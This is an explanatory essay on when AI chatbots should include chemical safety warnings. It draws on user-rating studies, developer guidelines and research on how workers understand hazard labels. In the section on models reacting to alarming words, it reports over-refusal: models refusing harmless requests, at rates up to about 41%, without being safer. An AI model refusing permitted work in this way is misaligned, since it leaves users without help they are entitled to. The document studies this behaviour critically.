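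A reminder such as "Please remember to always use chemicals responsibly," which contains no information, is much more likely to annoy users than a fact such as "Bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas," which leaves the decision to them.

### How people rate caveats

Evidence on user preferences supports only part of the case for leaving warnings out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Because several models answered each prompt, the researchers could compare answers to the same request. The table gives the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

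| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
| --- | --- |
| Greater length | +5.56 points |
| More lists and headings | +1.93 points |
| More words of caution, such as "risk" or "be careful" | +0.05 points |
| More refusals or disclaimers, such as "as an AI" | −2.14 points |

People gave lower ratings to answers with refusals and disclaimers, as those who favor leaving warnings out would expect. However, words of caution made almost no difference, and longer answers got higher ratings. The median answer was only 57 words long, so people may have liked the extra substance in longer answers, and this doesn't show that they would welcome a hundred words of standard warning text. The models date from late 2023, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The ratings also measure what people like, which may differ from what keeps them safe.

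Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to judge responses that ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. People preferred full answers. Partial answers, which gave general information without openly refusing, drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. The study did not test warnings, so it does not show whether people prefer full answers without them.

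### Models that react to alarming words

Supporters of leaving warnings out also worry that a model told to watch for danger will react to frightening words instead. There is good evidence of this in over-refusal, the researchers' term for a model rejecting a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a piece of software, which resembles a question about killing a snake. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found in *Which Words a Model Fears* that adding a single alarming word to a harmless prompt can make a model refuse it.

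*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights, many of them several generations old, on harmless prompts that look unsafe. Refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and models that refused more of these prompts were no better at avoiding unsafe answers to harmful ones. One small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, so a model can be safe without being excessively cautious.

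A needless warning is much less of a problem for the user than a needless refusal, because they still get their answer. The more serious problem for household chemistry is that a model that relied on alarming words might warn about the citric acid in a lemon cake but miss the danger of adding vinegar to a bucket of bleach, because "vinegar" doesn't sound alarming.

### The move to shorter answers

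Developers have been moving towards fewer caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* that users had found the previous version's answers sometimes "overly cautious or preachy", and that the new version would cut unnecessary refusals, moralizing introductions and "unnecessary caveats". A May update aimed for better pacing in practical help and fewer overly long answers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

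Supporters of leaving warnings out can reasonably take this as evidence of what users want, but it is weaker evidence about hazard warnings. OpenAI's main example is a question about long-distance archery, where the older model began by explaining at length what it could not help with. That introduction described the model's limits and did not warn about where an arrow might land. Disclaimers were already uncommon in many models, and *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that only 11% of 35,055 answers about mental health said that the model was not qualified to give medical advice.

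The two sides disagree about whether a sentence about chlorine is an "unnecessary" caveat. Shortening a source can also create a danger that wasn't in the original, as Alexa's one-sentence advice on washing-machine mould did.

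## The case for warning only when the answer could lead someone into danger

A model could take a middle position between warning in every answer and staying silent until the user asks. It would warn when following its answer, or making an easy mistake while doing so, could injure someone. It would put the warning at the relevant step and say what to do about the danger. On this view, a sentence about chlorine belongs in an answer about descaling a toilet but not in one about why vinegar smells.

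Users' mistakes count because an accident can follow a correct answer, as when someone cleans a bin with vinegar and then adds bleach because it still smells. The instructions didn't include bleach, but anyone who knows about cleaning could have predicted that the user might add it. Many other mishaps are possible but not worth mentioning. To decide which ones are, supporters would ask how bad the injury could be, how likely the mistake is, and whether the user probably knows about the danger already. In the CDC survey, far more people had heard about ventilation than about not mixing bleach with vinegar, so a model with room for one sentence should usually warn against mixing the two.

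The position of the warning matters because many people follow instructions as they read them. Advice to turn off the water heater is much more useful before the user pours acetone on the floor than three steps later.

### A flame test in 2022

A general warning can be accurate and still miss the danger, as an exchange from ChatGPT's first weeks shows. In December 2022 Ralph Stuart, a chemical safety specialist, asked the mailing list of the American Chemical Society's Division of Chemical Health and Safety whether anyone had found safety questions that the chatbot answered badly. In a reply archived in ILPI's *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety* (2022), Rob Toreki of Safety Emporium, a laboratory supplier, gave the example of asking it how to perform a flame test using methanol.

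A flame test identifies a metal by the colour its salts give to a flame, and some versions use methanol as the fuel. ChatGPT told the user to put on safety glasses and gloves, light a Bunsen burner, then pour a small amount of methanol onto a piece of ceramic. (It also got the test wrong by having the user identify the colour of the methanol's own flame.) The answer ended with a note that described methanol as flammable and potentially toxic and recommended ventilation, gloves and glasses.

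Toreki called these "generalized warnings that smack of SDS boilerplate" and predicted "eventual disaster" for anyone who followed the answer. He didn't say what the disaster would be, but the order of the steps suggests one. Methanol gives off enough vapour at room temperature to catch fire, so someone pouring it near a lit burner can ignite the stream and the bottle, and burning liquid can shoot out at whoever is in front of it. A reader could have followed everything in ChatGPT's note and still done this. The answer needed a warning to close the bottle and move it well away before lighting anything, and never to pour methanol near a flame.

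Toreki also asked about the "Rainbow Experiment", a classroom demonstration in which metal salts colour burning methanol. ChatGPT did not recognize the demonstration and gave him instructions for making a hologram with a laser pointer, so it could not warn him about the fire risk.

In *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety*, Stuart (2022) wrote that he did not expect a professional risk assessment from a chatbot. He thought a well-informed one could help laboratory workers and safety staff describe a risk in the same terms, with professionals still making the judgement. Someone cleaning a bathroom has no safety staff to consult, so the chatbot's wording matters more in that case.

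That version of ChatGPT is many generations old, and even at the time, one bad answer was not enough to show how often it failed. The exchange is now useful mainly as an example of how a hazard notice differs from a specific warning.

### OpenAI's rules on imminent harm

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition has a section called "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", which comes close to the middle position. The model should speak up when it identifies a dangerous situation, and should avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong. This rule is root-level, so neither users nor developers who build products on the model can switch it off. OpenAI illustrates it with sample answers marked as compliant or as violations.

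In one of OpenAI's examples, a user cooking on video steps away from a lit stove. The model should say nothing yet, and "Woah! Don't leave a pan unattended" is a violation because it "issues premature warning". Once black smoke rises from the pan, the model should mention it, and staying silent would be a violation. In unclear cases, OpenAI tells the model to wait until there is enough sign of imminent danger.

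This supports selective warnings, but the timing doesn't carry over well to text. A model watching a video can wait until it sees smoke before warning the user. After a model explains in writing how to descale a toilet, the user may never reply, even if they start coughing, so any warning should come before they do the step.

In another OpenAI example, a user shows the model how they chop vegetables, holding the knife so loosely that it could slip. The compliant answer points out the loose grip and recommends a video on knife handling. OpenAI treats "You're going to hurt yourself holding the knife like that!" as a violation and labels it "Warning without direction". It also rejects an answer that only recommends consulting professional guidance, because it "refuses to be helpful". A similar warning about a household chemical would be "Be careful, bleach is dangerous", which alarms the user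 without telling them what to avoid.

When a user gestures at a chainsaw and asks how to use it, the compliant answer assumes that they are a beginner and recommends professional guidance, in the same words that fail for the knife. OpenAI explains that the model should consider the level of risk and how much skill the user needs to manage it. One sentence can correct a loose grip on a knife, but a paragraph can't teach someone to handle a chainsaw. Most dangers from household cleaners are like the loose grip, because the user lacks a fact rather than a skill. Clearing a drain with concentrated sulphuric acid may be closer to the chainsaw.

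Detail can also do harm, as the gas leak example shows. A user smells gas in the kitchen and asks what to do first. The compliant answer suggests leaving the area, ventilating if that is safe, and contacting the emergency services or the gas provider. The violating answer tells the user to open the windows, unplug the stove and run to a neighbour's, and if that fails to try the main valve in the basement. This answer is more specific but worse, because pulling a plug can make a spark and the basement may be full of gas.

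Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI also tells the model to acknowledge its lack of expertise, suggest precautions, and give generic advice that is "common knowledge or a general best practice". Followed strictly, this instruction would produce something like ChatGPT's note on methanol. Common knowledge is also a poor standard for household chemicals, because the most valuable warning is often one that most people haven't heard. OpenAI's examples are mixed. When a user is working under unstable scaffolding, the compliant answer is that it "looks unsteady. Please be careful", which doesn't tell them to move.

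One way to reconcile these instructions is to let the level of detail depend on what the model can determine. It can't inspect a gas leak, so it should send the user outside and leave the rest to people who can. Bleach and acid react the same way in every bathroom, so the model can name the reaction without claiming a chemist's expertise. The warning "never mix bleach with acids" is also a general best practice under any interpretation.

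OpenAI doesn't always follow the middle position elsewhere in the document. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius and shows no sign of wanting to build it, the model may calculate the volume and then add that explosives "can involve serious safety risks". A strict supporter of selective warnings would leave that note out because the question doesn't involve handling explosives.

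### The 2026 revision

These examples date from October 2025, and OpenAI has since changed the document several times. The largest revision came on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganized the rules around five values. OpenAI treats fidelity to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and taking care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Accounting for those consequences is close to asking what mistake an answer might lead someone to make.

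OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, leaving the model to adapt to what people prefer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. A user who wants a label-style notice under every answer could presumably ask for one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, but objected that OpenAI's explanation of its root-level rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm. He summed up the company's view of human control as warning people who are about to do something foolish and then letting them do it. The middle position likewise lets an adult who has read about chlorine decide to go ahead.

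Neither Newsroom America nor Constantin reports whether the later edition kept the pan, knife and chainsaw examples, so they are evidence of OpenAI's thinking in October 2025 and may not be its current rules. With both editions, OpenAI also acknowledged that its models did not yet fully behave as described.

### Anthropic on dangerous drug interactions

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives its model before a conversation starts. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) publishes the one its chatbot Claude used in September 2026. Under this prompt, if someone asks about illegal drugs, Claude should decline to give a protocol for doses, timing or combinations. It "can and should" still give life-saving information, such as dangerous interactions, the signs of an overdose and when to get help.

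Claude therefore gives the warning even when it withholds the rest of the answer. The instruction doesn't cover cleaning products, which are legal, but the same reasoning applies. If Claude should tell someone it declines to help that two substances are dangerous together, it should also tell someone it is helping to clean a toilet.

Other lines in the prompt support keeping such a warning short. Claude should keep disclaimers and caveats brief, spend most of the response on the main answer, and treat users as capable adults unless it suspects that they are minors. But Anthropic also advises that saying less is safer if a conversation "feels risky or off", which could work against safety. That advice makes sense when someone seems to want a weapon, but it would be bad advice for someone who reports that their bathroom smells like a swimming pool and their eyes are stinging.

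### Removing limescale from a toilet

Suppose a user asks how to get limescale off a toilet bowl. Limescale is mostly calcium carbonate, which acids dissolve. Bleach can whiten it but doesn't dissolve it, so people often try bleach first and then turn to an acid, when some of the bleach may still be in the bowl. The woman in the poison centre's case made the same mistake by using bleach after an acid.

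With no warning, a model might answer in 40 words:

"Push most of the water out of the bowl with the toilet brush. Sprinkle about 100 grams of citric acid over the scale and pour in half a litre of warm water. Leave it for an hour, scrub, and flush."

A hazard notice would go underneath. Suppliers commonly classify citric acid as an eye irritant, and often as a respiratory irritant too, so the notice might read:

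According to its label, which is marked "Warning", the product causes serious eye irritation and may cause respiratory irritation. The listed precautions are to avoid breathing the dust, wear eye protection, and use the product only outdoors or in a well-ventilated area. The first aid for eye contact is to rinse the eyes carefully with water for several minutes, take out any contact lenses that come out easily, and then keep rinsing. The label also calls for keeping the container tightly closed in a well-ventilated place and disposing of it and its contents under local rules. The supplier is listed on the container.

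A specific warning would instead go at the start, before any acid is in the bowl:

"First flush away any bleach or toilet cleaner in the bowl, and don't add bleach until you have flushed the acid away, because bleach and acid together give off poisonous chlorine gas."

| Version | Total length | Dangers named | What a hurried reader probably takes away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 40 words | None | Use citric acid and wait an hour |
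| Hazard notice | 107 words | Eye and airway irritation | The same, and perhaps that the powder stings |
| Specific warning | 71 words | Chlorine from bleach and acid | Flush first and keep bleach out of it |

The notice is the longest version and the only one that mentions eyes, but it doesn't mention bleach, because a label describes a product on its own. For household vinegar, the notice could contain even less, since European rules classify acetic acid as an irritant only from 10% and kitchen vinegar is usually weaker. A developer could add a line about bleach, as the checked list described earlier would, but the user would then find the most important fact among half a dozen others, below instructions they may already have started to follow.

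The specific warning also has gaps. It leaves out eye protection, which is reasonable for citric acid but would be a mistake for a strong hydrochloric acid descaler that could splash. It would also fail in a house with a bleach tablet in the cistern, where every flush adds bleach to the bowl. A model could add clauses about the tablet, the splash and the dust until it had rebuilt the notice. Someone has to decide where to stop, and the middle position includes no formula for that.

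### A short warning with the full sheet behind it

A layered design avoids part of this problem by separating what everyone sees from what people can look up. The sentence about bleach stays in the answer. Below it, a link marked "More about citric acid" opens the hazard notice, and another opens the supplier's safety data sheet. Pictograms, labels and data sheets already work together somewhat like this.

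The design serves the minority who want the whole list, such as someone with asthma or a parent deciding where to store the powder, without making everyone else scroll past it. It works only if the short answer is sufficient by itself, because many users will never open the full list. A developer trying to shorten answers might move the chlorine sentence behind the link and argue that the information was still available, but supporters of the middle position should treat that as leaving the warning out.

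A data sheet link also has to be for a specific product. If the user has typed only "descaler", the model could link to a page about citric acid when their bottle contains hydrochloric acid. It would be better to request the brand name or a photograph of the label before showing a link.

A voice assistant can't show links, so it would have to offer the second layer aloud, for example by saying "If you want, I can go through the full precautions." OpenAI has been training its chatbot not to end answers this way, and says a March 2026 update reduced "teaser-style phrasing", with "If you want…" as the first example. The aim was presumably to stop the model from prompting users to ask another question, but a developer who wanted spoken layers would need to make an exception.

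### Schools, laboratories and the general public

The right amount of hazard information also depends on who is asking. Under the October 2025 rules, OpenAI can vary some instructions by product or by the user's age, and developers can change many defaults for their own applications. A company selling a chatbot to laboratories could show a full hazard notice each time a procedure names a new chemical, since laboratory staff have the training to use it.

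A school's chatbot would need to answer differently, because pupils may not know what "well-ventilated" means in practice and an adult is usually responsible for them. It could warn about a wider range of mistakes, choose safer methods where they exist, and tell pupils to check with the teacher before handling anything. OpenAI moved in this direction in December 2025 with principles for users aged 13 to 17. They say the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities, offer safer alternatives and encourage users to involve trusted adults.

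By default, the general public would see only the specific warning, with the notice one click away. Users could also change this default. A professional cleaner, for example, could tell the chatbot once to skip reminders about gloves.

These settings can mislead a model as well as inform it. A laboratory account may belong to a student in their first week, and a child may be using an adult's account. The 2026 revision gives more weight to past conversations and memories as clues to what people want, though Mowshowitz notes that it also includes an instruction not to overgeneralize from them. A user who mentioned last month that they work in a laboratory may know a lot about solvents without knowing anything about toilet cleaner. The safest approach therefore seems to be to let audience settings add information or remove routine reminders, but not remove a warning about a poisonous gas that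 the answer could lead someone to make.

### Who decides what is dangerous

Critics of the middle position point out that the model has to judge which answers are dangerous, and users get no sign when it misses one. Once users are accustomed to warnings that appear only when needed, they may take an answer without one as an assurance that the method is safe. A universal rule avoids this misreading because every answer carries a warning.

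Supporters can reply that universal notices don't remove the need for judgement. The citric acid notice followed the label faithfully but didn't mention bleach, so somebody would have had to decide to add that. A model also has to judge danger to choose a method. If it can't tell that bleach and acid are dangerous together, it might recommend using both, which would be a problem under any warning policy.

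Developers can also require warnings about the most common dangers. Poison centres already know which household mixtures hurt people, so the checked list described earlier could include these warnings. If an answer recommended an acid cleaner without warning against mixing it with bleach, a program would send the answer back to the model. The model's judgement would then matter mainly for rarer cases.

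For those cases, the model could warn when in doubt, since leaving out a needed warning can put someone in hospital and reading an unneeded one takes only a few seconds. But if it warns too readily, it will again put a notice on every answer, and people may stop reading them. OpenAI makes a similar point about software that acts on a user's behalf, where asking for permission at every trivial step could train people to approve everything automatically. How far a model should lean towards warning depends on how often it misses real hazards and how quickly people stop reading the warnings.

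The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide is still a hard case. The question "What can chloride be replaced with?" mentions no task, and no list of cleaning accidents would include it. The best reply may be to ask what the replacement is for, because the right answer for a cleaning product is completely different from the right answer for a diet. OpenAI discourages trivial clarifying questions but allows them when the user's intent is unclear. If the man had answered that he wanted something to put on his food, the model would have had a clear reason to warn him.

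## Do workers understand and use chemical hazard information?

A hazard notice helps only people who understand it. Workers are a good group in which to measure understanding because they see chemical labels often and have usually had some training. The GHS editors drafted a comprehension test before the UN endorsed the scheme. The United Nations' *Comprehensibility Testing Methodology* (2002) focuses on workers and consumers in developing countries, and much of the later evidence on symbols comes from outside Europe and North America.

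### Which symbols workers recognize

*Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar, Dalvie and Rother, 2016) found fewer than ten studies that tested whether people remembered hazard information, so it relied mainly on tests of whether people understood it. In one South African study, only three of twelve warning symbols were understood by more than half of the workers: the skull and crossbones (81%), the flammable symbol (61%) and the explosive symbol (54%). Elsewhere, the review gives 98% and 93% for the first two, apparently from the same study, so the exact figures are doubtful.

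Another South African study tested 115 pesticide-exposed farm workers on ten pictograms from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The instruction to wear gloves was the only one that more than half of the workers understood (75%), and 52% did not know that pesticide labels had these pictograms. Without training, the workers drew on their own surroundings to interpret the pictures. People who do that may not notice when they get the meaning wrong.

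Sathar and colleagues also cite a study of 150 Malaysian industrial workers, in which 99% understood the flammable symbol and 27% understood the compressed gas symbol. Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues (2010), who ran the study, were more positive in *Analysis of the Comprehensibility of Chemical Hazard Communication Tools*, concluding that almost all the GHS pictograms met the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) criterion for comprehension.

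How many warning signs count as understood depends on the pass mark. In *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, Mehrifar, Ramezanifar and colleagues (2023) tested 68 cleaners at four Tehran hospitals in August 2022 on eleven signs. Only two signs met the American threshold, which they put at 85%, while seven met the ISO threshold, which they put at 67%.

The cleaners' lowest result was 25%, for the skin irritant sign. That figure may be a mistake, because the results for the four hospitals add up to 30 cleaners (44%), but the reported total is 17. The test was also fairly easy, since each sign had its meaning printed beside it and the cleaners chose "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I do not know". They would probably have scored lower if asked to explain an unlabelled sign.

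Two later surveys found similar gaps. *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices* (Taskingul, Kiran and Emerce, 2024) surveyed 608 staff at a hospital in Yozgat, Turkey. *Assessment of the State of Knowledge of Chemical Safety* (Hormozi, Laal and colleagues, 2025) used a multiple-choice test with 80 industrial workers in Zahedan, Iran.

| Symbol | Tehran cleaners | Yozgat hospital staff | Zahedan industrial workers |
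| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flammable | 88% | 88% | 96% |
| Explosive | 71% | 56% | 100% |
| Toxic | 78% | 51% | 81% |
| Corrosive | 78% | – | 38% |
| Oxidizing | 51% | 17% | – |
| Gas under pressure | 38% | 15% | – |
| Irritant | 25% | 8% | – |

The tests differed too much to show whether one group knew more than another, but the ranking of symbols by how well people understood them was similar in each. A flame looks like the hazard it represents, while an exclamation mark, the GHS symbol for irritation, doesn't suggest any particular hazard.

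This is awkward for a chatbot notice, because household products would often call for the exclamation mark. The acetone notice earlier included it, and one for citric acid would too. The Turkish staff included 104 doctors and 264 nurses, but only about one in thirteen of the whole group knew the irritant symbol.

Some workers also don't know what the signal words on chemical labels mean. In Zahedan, 79% of workers knew what "danger" indicates and 61% knew what "warning" indicates. The GHS uses the two words to rank severity, but they mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English.

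Workers also need to remember a label when they can't look at it. *Demographic determinants of chemical safety information recall in workers and consumers* describes a test of this with 315 South African workers and 87 consumers. Sathar and colleagues report that workers in South Africa and Malaysia who saw a label for one minute most often remembered the pictogram. Workers often misunderstand this part of the label.

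### Sentences are easier than symbols

People understand hazards much better when they can read them in full sentences. *Comprehension of hazard communication* (Boelhouwer, Davis and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in the United States. In the first, 88 students and 45 hazard communication experts answered questions about two unnamed chemicals and could consult the data sheets. The second used twelve GHS labels and added a group of 21 workers.

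| Material in view | Untrained students | Workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety data sheet | 67% correct | Not tested | 86% correct |
| Label | 89% correct | 91% correct | 92% correct |

Expertise made a large difference with the data sheets and almost none with the labels. Students and experts who had to answer from memory after reading a label scored 80% and 81%, respectively. An untrained person can evidently understand a sentence such as "Causes skin irritation", even on a crowded label. The sample label that Boelhouwer and colleagues reproduce has more than a dozen hazard statements.

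These scores measure what university students can find on a label when a question prompts them to look. A person who wants to clean a bath has no such prompt. The scoring was also generous in that everyone got full marks on a question if the label gave no guidance on it.

Adding pictograms to the data sheets helped people answer questions about physical hazards such as fire, but not questions about health effects, perhaps because a single health pictogram can stand for cancer, genetic damage or several other harms. On the labels, hazard pictograms slightly lowered people's ratings of the danger, from 5.4 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Adding pictograms to a chatbot's answers therefore might not make users take them more seriously.

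### Safety data sheets in use

Miller (2020), in *Factors Affecting Comprehensibility of the Globally Harmonized System of Chemicals*, traces the first data sheets to the 1950s, when companies intended them for their safety professionals. Employers and ordinary employees are now the main users.

*Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol, Hurrell and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 24 studies of the older sheets, spanning more than 15 years. Most of the accuracy studies found sheets that left out some of the chemicals in a product, including known carcinogens and substances that cause serious allergies. Workers had trouble with complex language and poor layout, and many did not use the sheets. OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* raised the GHS as a longer-term remedy, partly because it would standardize the format.

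A standard format has not made safety data sheets easy to read. In *Safety Data Sheets as a Hazard Communication Tool*, Ho and Tenkate (2024) examined 45 Canadian sheets dated 2019 or later, each from a different manufacturer. The average sheet required a reading level between grades 9.6 and 13.7, depending on the readability formula, whereas health educators consider grades 6 to 8 minimally acceptable for readers with weak literacy. Ho and Tenkate also used a checklist for judging whether such readers could use a document, and rated 39 of the 45 sheets "not suitable". Because the checklist was designed for patient leaflets, they then adapted it to data sheets, and 23 still failed.

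Ho and Tenkate also found mismatches between sections. In 56% of the sheets, the first-aid instructions did not properly match the hazards listed in section 2, and in 49%, the section on protective equipment did not address those hazards. These were their own judgements, and they cite a Health Canada audit of 188 sheets that found a lower rate of first-aid mismatches (17%). Even at that rate, someone who read only one section could easily misunderstand the hazards.

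In the largest recent check, inspectors in 28 European countries examined more than 2,500 safety data sheets in 2023. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reported in a November 2024 podcast that 35% broke the rules and that 27% contained information the inspectors considered incorrect or implausible. Some of the failures concerned new requirements that matter little to someone cleaning a sink, such as information on nanomaterials. But the most common problem in section 2 was a wrong or incomplete classification. The classification determines the label's pictograms and signal word, so a chatbot that copied its hazard notice from such a sheet would repeat the error.

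Two earlier European projects found that 48% and 52% of safety data sheets broke the rules. Abdulqadir Mohamad Suleiman, who chaired the working group behind the 2023 inspections, thought the sheets had improved but warned that the projects had checked slightly different things. Suppliers failed to deliver the sheets in only about 4% of the cases checked.

It is harder to say how many workers read safety data sheets. Boelhouwer and colleagues describe a study of electroplating workers who learned most of their practices from coworkers. The platers knew the immediate dangers from experience but did not fully understand the long-term ones. Of the experts in that study, 92% thought the sheets were too complex for the platers, but only 32% of the platers agreed. The platers may have been right, or they may not have read enough of the sheets to judge. In Boelhouwer's own experiment, participants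 had the sheets available but reported consulting them for only 61% of the yes-or-no questions.

Students, homemakers and firefighters put health effects first when researchers asked them how they would order the information on a data sheet. Interviews and surveys in small British firms suggested that general chemical information meant little to most users, who thought about a chemical in terms of the job they did with it. This is a reason to prefer warnings about a specific job, such as "flush the bleach away before you add the acid", to general descriptions of a substance, such as "causes serious eye irritation".

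### What training adds

Sathar and colleagues describe two American experiments by Lesch, who recruited members of the public through newspaper advertisements for at least the first one. Participants learned a symbol's name, a sentence describing it, and a story about an accident in which it mattered. Their understanding improved in both experiments. After training, younger participants got 88% right and older ones 68% in the 2003 experiment, compared with 43% and 41% in a similar experiment in 2008. The review does not give the scores from before the training, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

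Evidence from workplaces is weaker because it compares people who happened to have had training with people who had not. The Turkish hospital staff who had received safety training were more likely to know the symbols, but they may already have been more interested in safety. Ta and colleagues also credited training and education for the good results in Malaysia, and in Zahedan, workers with a university education averaged 87 out of 100 on the whole test, against 79 for the others.

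Ordinary training can still leave large gaps. In Yozgat, 477 of the 608 staff had received training on occupational risks, but only 48 of the 608 knew the irritant symbol, so at most about 10% of the trained staff knew it. In Zahedan, 79 of the 80 workers had received training on chemical hazards. All but one knew what to do about a spill, but only 34% correctly answered a question about when to wear protective glasses.

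These results show that a developer can't assume that a user who works with chemicals knows the symbols. Even in the laboratory setting described earlier, where a chatbot shows a full notice for each new chemical, the notice would need to put the hazards in words. The results don't show that people can't learn the symbols, since a course on chemical safety may spend very little time on them.

### Understanding and behaviour

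Most of this research measures what people know. Boelhouwer and colleagues cite a 1989 review in which DeJoy criticized studies of safety warnings for testing whether people understood the warnings but not whether they followed them. Their own experiments also tested understanding. They mention one older experiment in which adding a pictogram to a written warning did not make people more likely to follow it.

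Taskingul and colleagues did ask about behaviour. More than half of the Turkish staff (53%) said their workload kept them from using protective equipment. Among the 49 who prepared chemotherapy drugs, 14 always wore surgical or examination gloves and 11 always worked in a safety cabinet. Hospital staff who prepare these drugs presumably know the drugs are toxic, so another notice is unlikely to change much, though more time or more staff might.

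These figures come from one hospital and are self-reported, so staff may have overstated how careful they were. The researchers did not measure exposure. The survey gives good evidence that lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle, but little indication of how much injury better labels would prevent.

Mehrifar and colleagues found that cleaners who understood more signs also tended to score higher on a safety culture questionnaire (a correlation of 0.31). That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores, and the questionnaire measured attitudes. The correlation could also arise because well-run hospitals produce both better attitudes and better knowledge of signs. Stronger evidence would come from giving some workplaces clearer labels and others the usual ones, then comparing exposures or injuries over a year or two.

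Hazard advice could be easier or harder to follow at home than at work. Someone cleaning a toilet at home has no supervisor but is usually under less pressure than a nurse. They may not own goggles, so following a notice to wear eye protection would mean stopping to buy some. Flushing the toilet before adding acid takes a few seconds and requires no equipment. Busy people seem more likely to follow this kind of advice, although none of these studies tested it.

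### What carries over to a chatbot

Trained workers misread pictograms and data sheets, so it is reasonable to guess that untrained users would do worse with them. But evidence suggests that untrained users can understand written hazard statements about as well as experts, since students with a label in front of them scored within three percentage points of the experts. The case against a hazard notice therefore can't rest on the claim that people won't understand its sentences. Whether they would read them or act on them is a separate question.

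A chatbot also has an advantage over a label, because users can ask it what the exclamation mark means and how the hazard applies to the job they are doing. ECHA's staff advised suppliers to tailor data sheets to their customers' uses and not to overload them with information. A supplier can do this only roughly, for a whole group of customers, but a chatbot could do it for one person's task. It could use something like Lesch's method by naming the hazard, explaining it in a sentence and describing how an accident happens.

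Explaining a symbol on request helps only people who realize they don't understand it. The South African farm workers had their own meanings for the pictograms, so they would have had little reason to ask. A chatbot that printed an exclamation mark and waited for questions would miss people like them. It could write "this powder irritates your eyes" instead.

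## Do warnings change what consumers do?

People can understand a warning and still fail to follow it. Someone who reads "flush away any bleach before you add the acid" may decide that the bowl looks clean enough, or forget the advice by the time they find the acid. Studies of shoppers, households and chatbot users give some idea of how often warnings change what people do, although many measure memory or intentions rather than behaviour.

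### From noticing to acting

*Communicating Risks and Benefits*, a guide to explaining risks to the public, reproduces a model by the warnings researcher Wogalter that divides how a warning is processed into stages. The model begins with the source of the warning and the channel that carries it. The reader's attention then has to switch to the warning and stay there. The remaining stages are comprehension and memory, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and finally behaviour.

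Researchers often condense this process to five stages: attention, comprehension, recall, judgement (how dangerous the reader thinks the product is) and behaviour. Some people fail to get through each stage. If 80% of the users who reached each stage got through it, only about a third of all users would act on the warning.

Factors other than the warning also have more influence on the later steps in the chain. Whether someone notices a warning depends largely on the warning itself, but whether they put on gloves also depends on whether they own any, how rushed they are, and how many times they have cleaned the bath without them and been fine.

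A change that helps at one stage may do nothing at the next. The guide reports that the words "Government Warning" helped people detect alcohol warnings faster, and that people remembered more of an alcohol warning if they heard it than if they only saw it on video. The second finding is mildly encouraging for voice assistants, but neither shows how much people went on to drink.

### Safe use and giving up

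*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis that pools 243 effect sizes from 66 articles, more than three times as many effect sizes as the largest previous meta-analysis. It examines the same five stages as Argo and Main's 2004 meta-analysis. The results differed between labels meant to make people use less of a product or stop using it and labels meant to show them how to use it safely. The table gives the correlations for each type, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

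| Stage | Labels meant to make people cut down or stop | Labels about safe use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgement | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

People can follow a warning about household chemicals with little sacrifice. Poison centres want them to avoid mixing cleaners, not to stop cleaning the toilet. Someone who flushes away the bleach before using citric acid still gets rid of the limescale, whereas a smoker who obeys a warning gives up something they enjoy and may be addicted to.

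Even recent evidence about tobacco and alcohol warnings is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to warnings about bleach. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis that found both effects. Interest and intentions come before behaviour, and quitting vaping takes much more effort than opening a window when using bleach.

If half of a group see a label, and half of the whole group take the precaution it recommends, a correlation of .39 means that about 70 in 100 of those who saw the label take the precaution, compared with 30 in 100 of those who didn't. With a correlation of .18, the figures are 59 and 41. For the same correlation, the gap is smaller when the precaution is rare or nearly universal. If only 20% of the whole group take it, a correlation of .39 means about 36 in 100 compared with 4.

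Safe-use labels had a stronger effect on behaviour than on judgement, which is odd because effects usually shrink at each step from label to behaviour. People may be able to follow an instruction such as "wear gloves" without changing their minds about the danger, just as the Starbucks customers bought fewer calories without learning the calorie counts. The behaviour and judgement figures in the column may also come from different studies, and so from different people. Experimenters who test whether people put on gloves also have to supply them, which makes the instruction easier to follow than it is at home.

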